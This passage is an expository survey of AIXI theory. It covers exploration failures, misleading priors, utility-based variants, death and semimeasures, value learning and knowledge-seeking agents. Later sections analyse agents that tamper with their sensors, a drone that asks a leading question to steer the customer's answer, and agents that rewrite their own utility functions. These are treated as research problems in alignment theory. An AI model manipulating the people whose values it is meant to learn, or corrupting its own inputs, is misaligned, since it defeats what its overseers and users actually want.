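The agent may also be unsure whether it can return. If it assigns probability $q$ to being able to return, independently of B's reward, then trying B is worth $0.4 + 0.27q$, and the agent tries it only if $q$ is above about 0.37. A prior can therefore prevent exploration just by assigning a high enough probability to a trap.

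### What AIXI achieves

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction. It chooses the policy with the highest value under the mixture, which is the policy's average value across all the environments, weighted by their current probabilities. *From AGI to ASI* identifies this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Other agents may receive more reward in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward under the same prior.

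AIXI also learns the value of its own policy, because its beliefs merge strongly with the truth along the histories it produces. A policy's value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if two probability assignments differ by at most $\delta$ on every event, the values they give to the policy also differ by at most $\delta$. Strong merging is therefore sufficient for every discount function, while for weak merging Leike's theorem also requires a bounded effective horizon.

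Neither property implies that the agent ends up acting well. The self-optimizing theorem shows that the Bayesian agent's value converges to the best possible value in the true environment, but only under a strong condition. There must be a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that, in every environment of the class, the value of $\pi_t$ after the history up to step $t$ converges to the best possible value.

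The proof compares policies by their shortfall in each environment, which is how far a policy's value falls below the best value there. The average shortfall of $\pi_t$ tends to 0, and the Bayesian policy's average shortfall is no larger because that policy maximizes the mixture value. No shortfall is negative, so the true environment's term in the average, its shortfall multiplied by its current weight, also tends to 0. With probability 1 this weight stays above some positive number, so the shortfall itself tends to 0.

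Leike reports that the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's original statement was not explicit about how the histories arise. The theorem's condition and conclusion refer to the same histories. If some other policy has explored enough, a Bayesian agent that takes over can use what that policy found to act well. To conclude that the agent does well on its own, one must verify that the condition holds for the histories the agent itself produces.

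Hutter did this for finite ergodic Markov decision processes, provided that the effective horizon grows without limit. For any chosen level of confidence, a policy can explore all of such a process from scratch in a fixed number of steps, and those steps take up a vanishing share of the horizon as it grows. The two levers show the same effect if the agent can go back after pulling B. An agent that gives the good case a probability of 0.05 never tries B at a discount factor of 0.9, because 0.05 is below 1/11. With weights $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$, the same agent first pulls B at step 37, because by then losing one step matters little.

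The result applies to an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic processes, so it doesn't carry over to AIXI, whose class contains every computable environment. In one of these environments, pulling the permanent version of lever B brings reward forever, and in another it ends all reward. The agent sees the same things in both while it stays with A, so no policy is close to optimal in both.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

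Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure turns this into a number by averaging the agent's value at the start of its life over all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^\pi_\nu .$$

The weights $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$ are largest for simple environments. The sum equals the policy's value under the mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Hutter had earlier called this property balanced Pareto optimality.

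The class includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1, whatever the agent does, and another that always gives 0. Both have positive weight, so no policy can score exactly 1 or exactly 0. A very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one, because minimizing reward is the same problem as maximizing it with the rewards inverted.

Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after step 44 carry less than 1 percent of the total weight. A program that stores a table of AIXI's responses to every possible history in the first 44 steps, and then takes any actions afterward, scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Such a table exists because the number of these histories is finite, even though no program computes AIXI's actions in general.

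### When AIXI stops exploring

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) recounts Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, meaning that the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero on average over time. Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other sends the agent on a detour without reward, then returns it to where it started. The detour gets longer over time, so that one starting at step $t$ covers all but a fraction $1/t$ of the discounted weight. At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour lasts 44 steps at $t=100$ and 66 steps at $t=1000$.

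Suppose AIXI took the detour infinitely often. Whenever it starts the detour, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$. Its estimate of that value converges to the truth, so the estimate at these times also tends to 0. But the true environment is deterministic and always predicts the observations correctly, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w$. Taking the safe action forever is worth 0.5 in this environment, and hence at least $w/2$ under the mixture. AIXI always follows the policy with the highest estimated value, so its estimate is also at least $w/2$. This contradicts the estimate tending to 0, so AIXI takes its last detour at some step $t_0$.

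A second environment behaves identically until the agent returns from this last detour. After that, the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 immediately and at every later step, instead of starting a detour. AIXI sees the same percepts in both environments, so it makes the same choices. From then on, its value in the second environment is 0.5 below the best possible value at every step, so the gap does not vanish even on average.

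Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that more exploration is not worthwhile. The second environment depends on when the agent stops exploring, so the theorem doesn't show that AIXI does badly in most environments. But it holds for every universal prior, so choosing a better reference machine doesn't avoid the problem. Agents that explore more than AIXI can meet the standard under suitable discounting.

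The proof shows that AIXI can stop exploring while it is still very uncertain about the environment, because it stops when it expects exploration to lose more reward than it gains. The agent that believes lever B is permanent reaches that point before its first action. *From AGI to ASI* therefore describes AIXI too favourably when it says that AIXI naturally ceases to explore once it is sufficiently certain about the environment.

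### Priors that mislead AIXI

Orseau's theorem concerns what AIXI misses after it has been running for a long time. Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky or adversarial prior can make it fail from the beginning. Their constructions work because a prior only has to give every computable environment some positive weight to count as universal. If we shrink all the weights in a universal mixture by the same factor and give the freed probability to one chosen environment, the result is still a universal mixture.

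Their indifference prior makes every action equally good for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program. The mask bits come from coin flips, so the rest of the program is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1 whatever the agent does. Averaged over all masks, the percepts don't depend on the actions, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

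Leike and Hutter point out that this machine is artificial. Its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, and the construction stops working if the agent's lifetime increases but the machine stays the same. Solomonoff induction has a similar weakness on short sequences.

The dogmatic prior is more troubling. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as the mixture $\xi$ does while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

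$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components give the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can change their relative weights, which remain $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99 percent sure that deviating from $\pi$ leads to permanent punishment. Deviating is then worth at most 0.0099 to it, even if it would earn the maximum reward under $\xi$. AIXI therefore continues to follow $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

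This is like the agent that refuses lever B, except that the trap now applies to every action that $\pi$ would not take. Even the easiest tasks are affected. In a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average. If the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and $\pi$ is right about only every third bit, then AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

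An agent that counts only the next reward escapes this particular trap, because the threat of punishment deters only agents that plan further ahead. Once it has learned that $\pi$ is about to predict the wrong bit, it expects almost no reward for obeying at that step, so it deviates and finds that no punishment follows. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a horizon of one step does succeed at sequence prediction.

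For every computable policy and every margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value is within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the policy need not be computable.

A bad prior can lead AIXI to avoid the actions that would produce evidence against that prior, whereas in Solomonoff induction the data eventually outweigh a bad prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem like the one for Kolmogorov complexity.

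### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any universal prior, and so for any choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

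Suppose a policy $\sigma$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in some. Then there is a history, consistent with both policies, after which they choose different actions. Some environment replays the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\sigma$, which contradicts the assumption. For example, if the policies first differ at the third step and the discount factor is 0.9, the difference in value is $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

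Leike and Hutter call such constructions buddy environments, because for any challenger to a policy $\pi$ there is one in which $\pi$ earns more reward. A buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, since its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many hidden states, so every policy is Pareto optimal even in much smaller classes of environments. Since this includes an agent that never does anything, Pareto optimality is no evidence in AIXI's favour.

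### Intelligence relative to a prior

The Legg–Hutter intelligence score distinguishes between policies, but the ranking depends on the prior. Whatever prior the test uses, some computable policies score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, for the same reason that a lookup table can score close to the highest. AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior imitates such a policy, so it scores highest under its own prior but close to the lowest under the test's prior.

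One can also fix the agent and change the measure. There is an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI takes, and reward 1 forever otherwise. If the measure's new prior gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also use dogmatic priors to prove that every computable policy, even one that does nothing, gets very nearly the maximum score under some universal prior.

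These results mean that the measure can no longer be called objective. It is still meaningful once someone has fixed a prior, because it then compares agents by how much reward they obtain across the environments that prior favours. In his later thesis, Leike concludes that AIXI must count as a relative theory of intelligence until someone offers new arguments for its optimality. He presents this as a serious challenge to Hutter's 2005 expectation that AIXI would prove universally optimal.

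### Can a natural reference machine solve the problem?

The machines behind such priors are contrived, and a more natural reference machine might give AIXI sensible beliefs, but choosing one requires a criterion for naturalness. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by letting universal machines simulate one another, with shorter simulation programs being more likely. He looked for a stable distribution over the machines, but no such distribution exists.

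A simpler criterion is that a machine and an accepted reference machine should each be easy to simulate on the other. The indifference prior fails this test if the agent lives long. For a lifetime of a million steps, simulating the accepted machine on the one that gives the indifference prior takes about a million extra bits. The dogmatic prior passes if its dogma is simple, as "always pull lever A" is. Leike and Hutter's bound for the same simulation is $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 10 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on how complex the dogma is, so complicated dogmas fail. Applying the criterion also requires that we already have an acceptable machine to compare with.

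*From AGI to ASI* suggests training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This should help against many bad priors. If the data contain histories in which an agent disobeyed $\pi$ and nothing bad happened, the punishing environment $\nu$ loses its weight. The remedy is incomplete because the same construction works with a punishment that begins only after the data end. The data can't show what happens to an agent that disobeys $\pi$ then, so the agent needs a prior that already assigns such threats low probability.

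### Is Bayes-optimality the right standard?

Another defence is that AIXI may never find the best policy, but that this is not a fault. An agent that believes lever B has a 60 percent chance of permanently ruining it has good reason not to pull the lever. On this view, asymptotic optimality is the wrong standard because it measures only what an agent eventually achieves, not what it loses along the way.

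One of Leike's examples supports this. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.95 at every pull. Among 100 others, one always pays 1 and the rest pay 0, but the agent doesn't know which one pays 1. Finding it takes about 50 pulls on average, nearly all without reward, and each pull after that earns only 0.05 more than the first machine would. Even without discounting, the agent needs more than 900 further pulls to make up for the reward lost in the search. At a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent rightly stays with the first machine forever.

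Leike and Hutter have their own doubts about asymptotic optimality. An agent can satisfy the weak version by entering a trap, where every policy is equally bad, so its own is optimal. Agents designed to meet the standard also have to take exploratory actions even when they expect those actions to lose a lot of reward or be extremely dangerous.

This defence works against Orseau's theorem. If the prior is reasonable, an agent that stops exploring because it expects to lose too much reward has made no mistake, even if it turns out to have missed something. The defence is much weaker against the dogmatic prior. An agent that obeys a foolish policy because its prior predicts an invented punishment for deviating is also Bayes-optimal, and such priors can justify nearly every computable policy's behaviour to within a small margin. Bayes-optimality tells an agent only how to act on its beliefs,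 so it is a demanding standard only when there is also a reason to hold those beliefs rather than others. For the universal prior, that reason would have to include an argument for the choice of reference machine.

An agent's designer may be content to use their own considered beliefs as the prior. The agent then acts as the designer would want, given those beliefs. This position is coherent, but it gives up the original goal of an agent that needs to be told almost nothing about its world.

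### How researchers regard AIXI now

AIXI remains the theory's standard of comparison. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls it a theoretical gold standard for a single agent because its hypotheses include arguably the most general environments. The paper also gives the dogmatic prior as an example of how the choice of prior can prevent AIXI from learning to act optimally. Leike and Hutter had earlier allowed that AIXI might still serve as a gold standard, as long as one remembers that it is relative to the choice of machine.

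*From AGI to ASI*, whose fourteen authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, describes a scale of machine intelligence that runs from human-level systems through superintelligence to AIXI. It uses the Legg–Hutter score to explain the scale but does not propose measuring any real system with it. It refers readers to the 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt for the full theory and its open problems.

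The paper also warns that a trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data, because AIXI is a learning algorithm and so corresponds to the model's architecture and training procedure together. Even then, a specialized method may do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks approaches all computable environments.

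The paper notes that the choice of reference machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit but may matter in practice. That is a fair summary for prediction, but the dogmatic prior shows that the choice can also matter in the limit for an agent, since a constant penalty of 7 bits can be enough to determine what the agent does for the rest of its life.

The paper lists other shortcomings that no choice of machine would remove. AIXI is incomputable, so it does not belong to its own class of hypotheses and cannot consider itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world. Critics may also doubt that average performance over all computable worlds is the right measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. Restricting the class to more relevant worlds would meet that objection but bring back the strong assumptions about the environment that the universal theory was meant to avoid.

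## AIXI with a utility function in place of reward

A designer can write a utility function into the agent once instead of supplying a reward from outside at every step. The function assigns a number to each history, and the agent maximizes expected utility using the same Bayesian mixture and expectimax planning as AIXI.

### Orseau's utility agents

Orseau introduced the general form in 2011. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, states it as an agent with a bounded function $u$ that scores the history at every step. The value of a policy is then

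$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k\,u(h_{1:k}) \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right].$$

AIXI is the special case in which $u$ returns the reward in the latest percept. Other choices of $u$, such as information gain, need no reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes another, used by the goal-seeking agent from Orseau's work with Mark Ring. This agent's utility is 1 at the step where it reaches a fixed goal, which can happen only once, and 0 at all other steps. Utility $t$ steps ahead has weight $2^{-t}$. Reaching the goal for certain in three steps is therefore worth 0.125, and the agent prefers a gamble that reaches it in one step with probability 0.3 and otherwise never, which is worth 0.15.

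Unlike AIXI, a utility agent knows from the start what it is to maximize, so it has only the world to learn about.

However, using a utility function does not by itself rule out any behaviour. Any restriction comes from the particular function the designer chooses. For any policy, the designer can set the utility to 1 at each step where the agent's action agrees with that policy and 0 elsewhere, which makes the policy optimal in every environment.

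### One score for a whole history

Wyeth and Hutter replace the step-by-step sum with a utility function that assigns a single non-negative number to an entire history. The agent follows a policy with the highest expected utility under the universal mixture. A discounted sum of non-negative rewards is one such utility function. Wyeth and Hutter cite Orseau, Hibbard and others as predecessors, but believe they are the first to define the general class rigorously.

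Not every function will do. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Formally, for every infinite history $\omega$,

$$u(\omega) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\,\inf_{\omega' \sqsupseteq\, \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega') = \lim_{n\to\infty}\,\sup_{\omega' \sqsupseteq\, \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega'),$$

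where $\omega'$ runs over all histories that begin with the first $n$ steps of $\omega$. Discounted rewards meet the condition, because rewards far in the future carry almost no weight.

Their example of what can go wrong without continuity has two actions, 0 and 1, and no discounting. The environment gives a reward only once, when the agent first takes action 1, and the reward at step $t$ is $1 - 1/t$. Taking action 1 at step 10 yields 0.9, waiting until step 100 yields 0.99, and never taking it yields 0. Acting one step later always yields more, so no policy is optimal. The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever. Histories in which it waits until step 10, 100 or 1,000 match that history for longer and longer, and their utilities approach 1, but the utility of waiting forever is 0.

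An earlier forum post by Alex Mennen, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), uses the same payoffs and works out what an AIXI-like agent would do. At each step, the agent picks the action that keeps the limit of achievable utility highest. Waiting always leaves that limit at 1, so the agent waits at every step and ends with a utility of 0.

Discounting removes the problem. If the reward at step $t$ has weight $0.9^t$, acting is worth 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4, and 0.472 at step 5, so the agent acts at step 4.

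The general proof takes a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. Because there are finitely many actions and percepts, some of these policies agree with a single policy on longer and longer initial stretches of history, and continuity guarantees that this policy's value equals the supremum. Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. For example, a utility function that is 1 if the agent never takes action 1 and 0 otherwise is discontinuous, but never taking action 1 is clearly optimal. The condition mainly excludes goals without a deadline, such as eventually reaching some state, for which an agent can always put off acting.

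For a designer who wants such a goal anyway, Mennen suggests choosing a small $\varepsilon$ at the start, picking any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the limit, and following it forever. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, acting at step 101 is good enough. The agent has to commit to this policy, because if it reconsidered at step 101, it would again find waiting better.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

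If the agent maximizes a sum of rewards, a program that stops producing percepts adds no further reward. But a utility function defined only on infinite histories is undefined for a history that ends at step 50.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure determines exactly one probability measure on the set of finite and infinite histories. Under this measure, the probability that a given finite history is the complete history equals the semimeasure loss at that point. A designer who takes the measure literally must therefore assign a utility to each finite history, whose end is usually interpreted as the agent's death.

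Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out this reading for agents that maximize reward in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. An agent dies at step $t$ if no percept arrives, and it cannot act afterwards because its policy needs a history that ends in a percept. They prove that every policy keeps its value if we instead model death as a special percept with reward 0 that repeats forever. The reward of 0 follows from the use of semimeasures and is not a separate design choice.

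Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can reverse the ranking when the interaction can end. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can earn 0.3 at every step or end the interaction at once, which is worth 0. It carries on. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, carrying on is worth −0.7 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent ends the interaction. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent whose rewards are all negative takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever it has one. They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, because such an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

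AIXI doesn't know its environment, and it can learn about its risk of death only from the steps it survives. Suppose the true environment ends the interaction with probability 0.1 at every step, while a rival hypothesis predicts the same percepts but no ending. If the two start with equal weight, each step the agent survives multiplies the ratio of the true hypothesis to its rival by 0.9, so after 20 steps the ratio is about 0.12. Death would favour the true hypothesis, but the agent learns nothing after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 along the history it lives through, even in a risky environment. The estimate can stay high for actions it does not take, so an agent that has always kept away from a cliff may still believe that the fall would kill it.

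### Silence as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program that gets stuck in a loop has failed as a predictor, but that is little evidence that the agent is about to die. They propose to treat the lost probability as ignorance about what comes next. They therefore allow any probability measure that gives every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does, so the lost probability may go to any continuation. Such a set of measures is called a credal set in the theory of imprecise probability.

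To get a single number from a credal set, they use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility function is

$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^{\infty} \nu(u \ge b)\,db .$$

Here $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the semimeasure's lower bound on the probability of the set of histories with utility at least $b$. For an ordinary probability measure, the formula gives the expected utility. For the semimeasures in question and a bounded utility function, it gives the lowest expected utility under any member of the credal set. The agent therefore chooses the policy that maximizes this minimum.

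The earlier three-program example of the universal prior gave probability 2/3 to a 0, 1/6 to a 1, and 1/6 to silence. Suppose a 0 has utility 1 and a 1 has utility 0.4. If silence means death, with utility 0, the expected utility is $2/3 + 0.4/6 \approx 0.73$. If silence means ignorance, the worst case assigns the missing 1/6 to the 1, and the expected utility is $2/3 + 0.4/3 = 0.80$. Solomonoff's rescaling, which divides the missing 1/6 between the 0 and the 1 in proportion to their probabilities, gives 0.88.

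For ordinary AIXI, the choice makes no difference. If the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum then equals AIXI's usual value.

The two readings separate in an environment they call perilous. The agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward equal to the number of the action. Each use of action 2 has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step $t$ have weight $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes action 1 gets a value of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$. An agent that always takes action 2 still receives rewards at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is

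$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If missing rewards are interpreted as death, always taking action 2 has value 2/3, and the safe action is better. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet value of always taking action 2 is higher than 2/3 because the possible rewards are 1 and 2, not 0. Each missing reward therefore counts as 1, the lowest possible reward. A reward is missing at step $t$ with probability $1 - 2^{-t}$, so this adds $\sum_t 2^{-t}(1-2^{-t}) = 2/3$. The total is 4/3, which makes always taking action 2 better than the safe action.

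| Policy | Silence as death | Silence as ignorance, rewards 1 and 2 | Silence as ignorance, rewards 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

A worst-case rule thus makes the agent take a 50% chance of ending everything at each step. The agent becomes cautious again if the designer adds a reward of 0 to the list of possible rewards, even though the environment never gives that reward.

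The ignorance reading removes the oddity that Martin and colleagues found, because adding a constant to every reward changes the Choquet value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. With rewards between −1 and 0, silence counts as −1 forever, so the agent has no reason to seek it. The death reading depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, and the ignorance reading on which rewards count as possible, either of which the designer may have fixed without much thought. Wyeth and Hutter also admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and that a well-founded way of rescaling might be better than either reading.

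### Approximating the value from below

The Choquet value has the technical advantage that a program can approximate it from below if the utility function is continuous and non-negative, and if both the utility function and the semimeasure can be approximated from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for the value of a policy and for the highest value any policy can reach. The estimate never falls because, as the computation finds more of the mixture's probability, less remains for the worst case.

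The death reading does not always have this property. If rewards can be negative, the estimate can fall when a newly found continuation brings a reward of −1 where the estimate had assumed death, which is worth 0.

The gain is smaller than it looks because an agent cannot tell which of two actions is better from estimates that only rise. The action with the lower estimate may still overtake the other. According to Wyeth and Hutter, the result does not directly improve on earlier proofs that a program can find a nearly optimal policy if it may revise its answer finitely often. It can help prove convergence for AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time.

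### The world behind the percepts

A designer can now give AIXI nearly any goal that can be stated in terms of histories, and nobody has to hand out rewards. Exploration and the choice of reference machine remain as difficult as before. Someone must also still write the utility function, but a history contains only actions and percepts, and people mostly care about what causes the percepts. If a hospital monitor shows a normal pulse, the history is the same whether the patient is well or the monitor is stuck.

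Mennen raised this objection to an earlier proposal by a forum author called Anja, who had replaced AIXI's reward sum with a utility function over histories. Such a function can penalize actions that look like tampering with the sensors, but the agent would exploit any gap in the prohibition. Mennen's alternative scores the program that generates the world, together with the agent's actions. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

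$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{<t}) = e_{<t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,\,a_{1:\infty}),$$

where the sum runs over the programs $q$ that fit the history, and $a_{1:\infty}$ is the sequence of actions that results when the policy interacts with $q$. The program and the actions together determine everything that happens, so $U$ can in principle look inside the program and check on the patient.

The proposal makes $U$ hard to define, because it has to identify a patient in the code of any program. The agent may also be unable to learn which program it is in. Suppose a 100-bit program contains a healthy patient, a 103-bit program contains a sick patient and a stuck monitor, and both give the same percepts whatever the agent does. The agent gives the healthy patient odds of 8 to 1, based on the program lengths and therefore on the choice of reference machine, and no observation can change those odds. A utility function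 over histories avoids this problem only because it cannot distinguish the two patients.

Hibbard had proposed a more practical version that begins by learning a model. For a training period the agent explores, and it then selects the single program $q$ that best explains its history, weighing fit against length. This program may be random and may have hidden internal states $z$. The utility of a history is the average over those states:

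$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z).$$

The designer does not know in advance what model the agent will learn, so the designer writes a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for something in the learned model that matches it.

In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them, and its utility is 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The third variable takes the value that one of the observed variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching always guesses correctly. If it stops watching, it has to extrapolate with a rule that fails 1 percent of the time per step, and the errors accumulate. After 70 steps its best guess is right only about 72 percent of the time, and in the long run it does no better than chance. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its sensors accurate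 rather than feed itself pleasant observations.

This reason no longer applies in a deterministic environment once the agent has learned an accurate model, because it can then predict everything without observing it. Hibbard also acknowledges that the case rests on examples, not a general proof. The specification "the environment variable that is not observed" works because exactly one variable fits it. If none fits, or several do, the agent may fail.

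The method therefore needs some advance knowledge of the environment. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world, but a model-based utility function is impossible if nothing is known about the environment. He adds that using reward instead does not remove this need, because if an environment's rewards accurately indicate what the agent should do, the designer already knows a good deal about that environment.

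New evidence can also change the agent's model, and therefore the utility of past events. For this reason, the agent in Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), re-evaluates the entire history at every step.

### Learning what to value

If nobody can write the utility function, the agent might learn it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, gave the agent a probability distribution over many candidate utility functions, which it updates as its history grows. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains how such an agent decides. It considers every possible future history $h$ and scores it with the distribution that would hold if that future came about. The value of a policy is

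$$\sum_{h} P^{\pi}(h) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\,u(h).$$

The post's example is a drone that can deliver a customer's sandwich to the office or to the customer's home. Suppose the drone assigns a 60 percent probability to the customer wanting it at the office. A correct delivery at home has utility 1, a correct delivery at the office has utility 0.5 because the sandwich arrives cold, and a wrong delivery has utility 0. The expected utility is 0.3 for flying straight to the office, 0.4 for flying straight home, and $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$ for asking first, so the drone asks. The scheme is attractive because the designer did not have to program the drone to ask.

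Now suppose the drone can ask a leading question to which every customer answers "home". If $P(u \mid h)$ treats every answer as true, the leading question has value 1 and the drone prefers it to the honest one. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies when agents that acquire their values have reason to interfere with how they acquire them, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem.

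Sound inference would also protect the drone. An answer that every customer gives is no evidence of what any of them wants, so the probability of "home" should stay at 0.4, and the leading question would be worth only 0.4. But the drone needs a correct account of how people's answers relate to their wishes, and it cannot learn one from experience, because no percept reveals the true utility function. The inner sum in Dewey's formula is itself a fixed function of the history, so a value learner is a utility agent of Orseau's kind. Its designer has to write the candidate functions and the rule for updating them instead of a single function.

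Goals that change over time also raise the question of which goals the agent should plan by. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Anja imagines a screen that displays the current utility function. One agent optimizes what the screen shows now and acts as if it would always do so. A second foresees changes and maximizes whatever the screen will show at each later step. A third judges everything by what the screen will show at the end, and Dewey's agent resembles this one. The second agent would welcome a change to a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

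Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined agents that can rewrite themselves in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They conclude that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of the changes and judges the future by its current utility function. None of Anja's three agents does both. The agent that plans by the present screen judges the future by its current utility function, but doesn't foresee that its later self may pursue other goals. An agent that meets both conditions keeps its utility function, including any mistakes in it.

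Most work on learning human values starts from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers values that would explain a person's actions, assuming that people act effectively to get what they want. When they do not, it can mistake a slip or a bad habit for a preference. People's actions also reveal only a small sample of their values, so an agent has to generalize from that sample to the rest. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem.

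The paper argues that values have a rational structure in which some give rise to others, so a Bayesian model of a person's mind can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. Someone who wants quiet at night because they value sleep will probably want a dark room too, even if nobody has seen them choose one. A simple utility function omits this structure because it records how much a person values each outcome but not why. According to the paper, researchers still have to develop methods for this kind of inference. Such methods would need their own assumptions about how one value leads to another.

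## Knowledge-seeking agents: information as the only goal

A knowledge-seeking agent is a utility agent whose utility depends on what it learns. The designer doesn't have to score outcomes or work out what people value, because the agent computes its utility from its own beliefs. Orseau proposed the first universal agent of this kind in 2011, as a model halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several intrinsic motivations (goals that need no outside reward), traces the basic idea to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995.

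AIXI often has to give up reward to explore. Aslanides notes that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this trade-off, because its only goal is to explore.

### Three measures of new knowledge

The three main agents plan exactly as AIXI does and differ from it only in their utility functions. For a percept $e$ that arrives after the current history and action, the utilities are

$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log_2 \xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\cdot\mid e}).$$

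Here $\xi(e)$ is the probability the mixture gave to the percept $e$, $w$ denotes the agent's current weights on the hypotheses, and $w_{\cdot\mid e}$ denotes its weights after updating on $e$ with Bayes' rule. The entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu$ measures the agent's uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses, 3 bits for eight, and 0 when the agent is certain.

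The Square and Shannon agents are entropy-seeking, which means they prefer percepts that they considered unlikely. This is a good way to learn in a deterministic environment, where each hypothesis gives a percept probability 1 or 0, so $\xi(e)$ is the total weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. A percept with probability 1/8 refutes hypotheses carrying 7/8 of the weight. Its utility is −0.125 for the Square agent and 3 bits for the Shannon agent.

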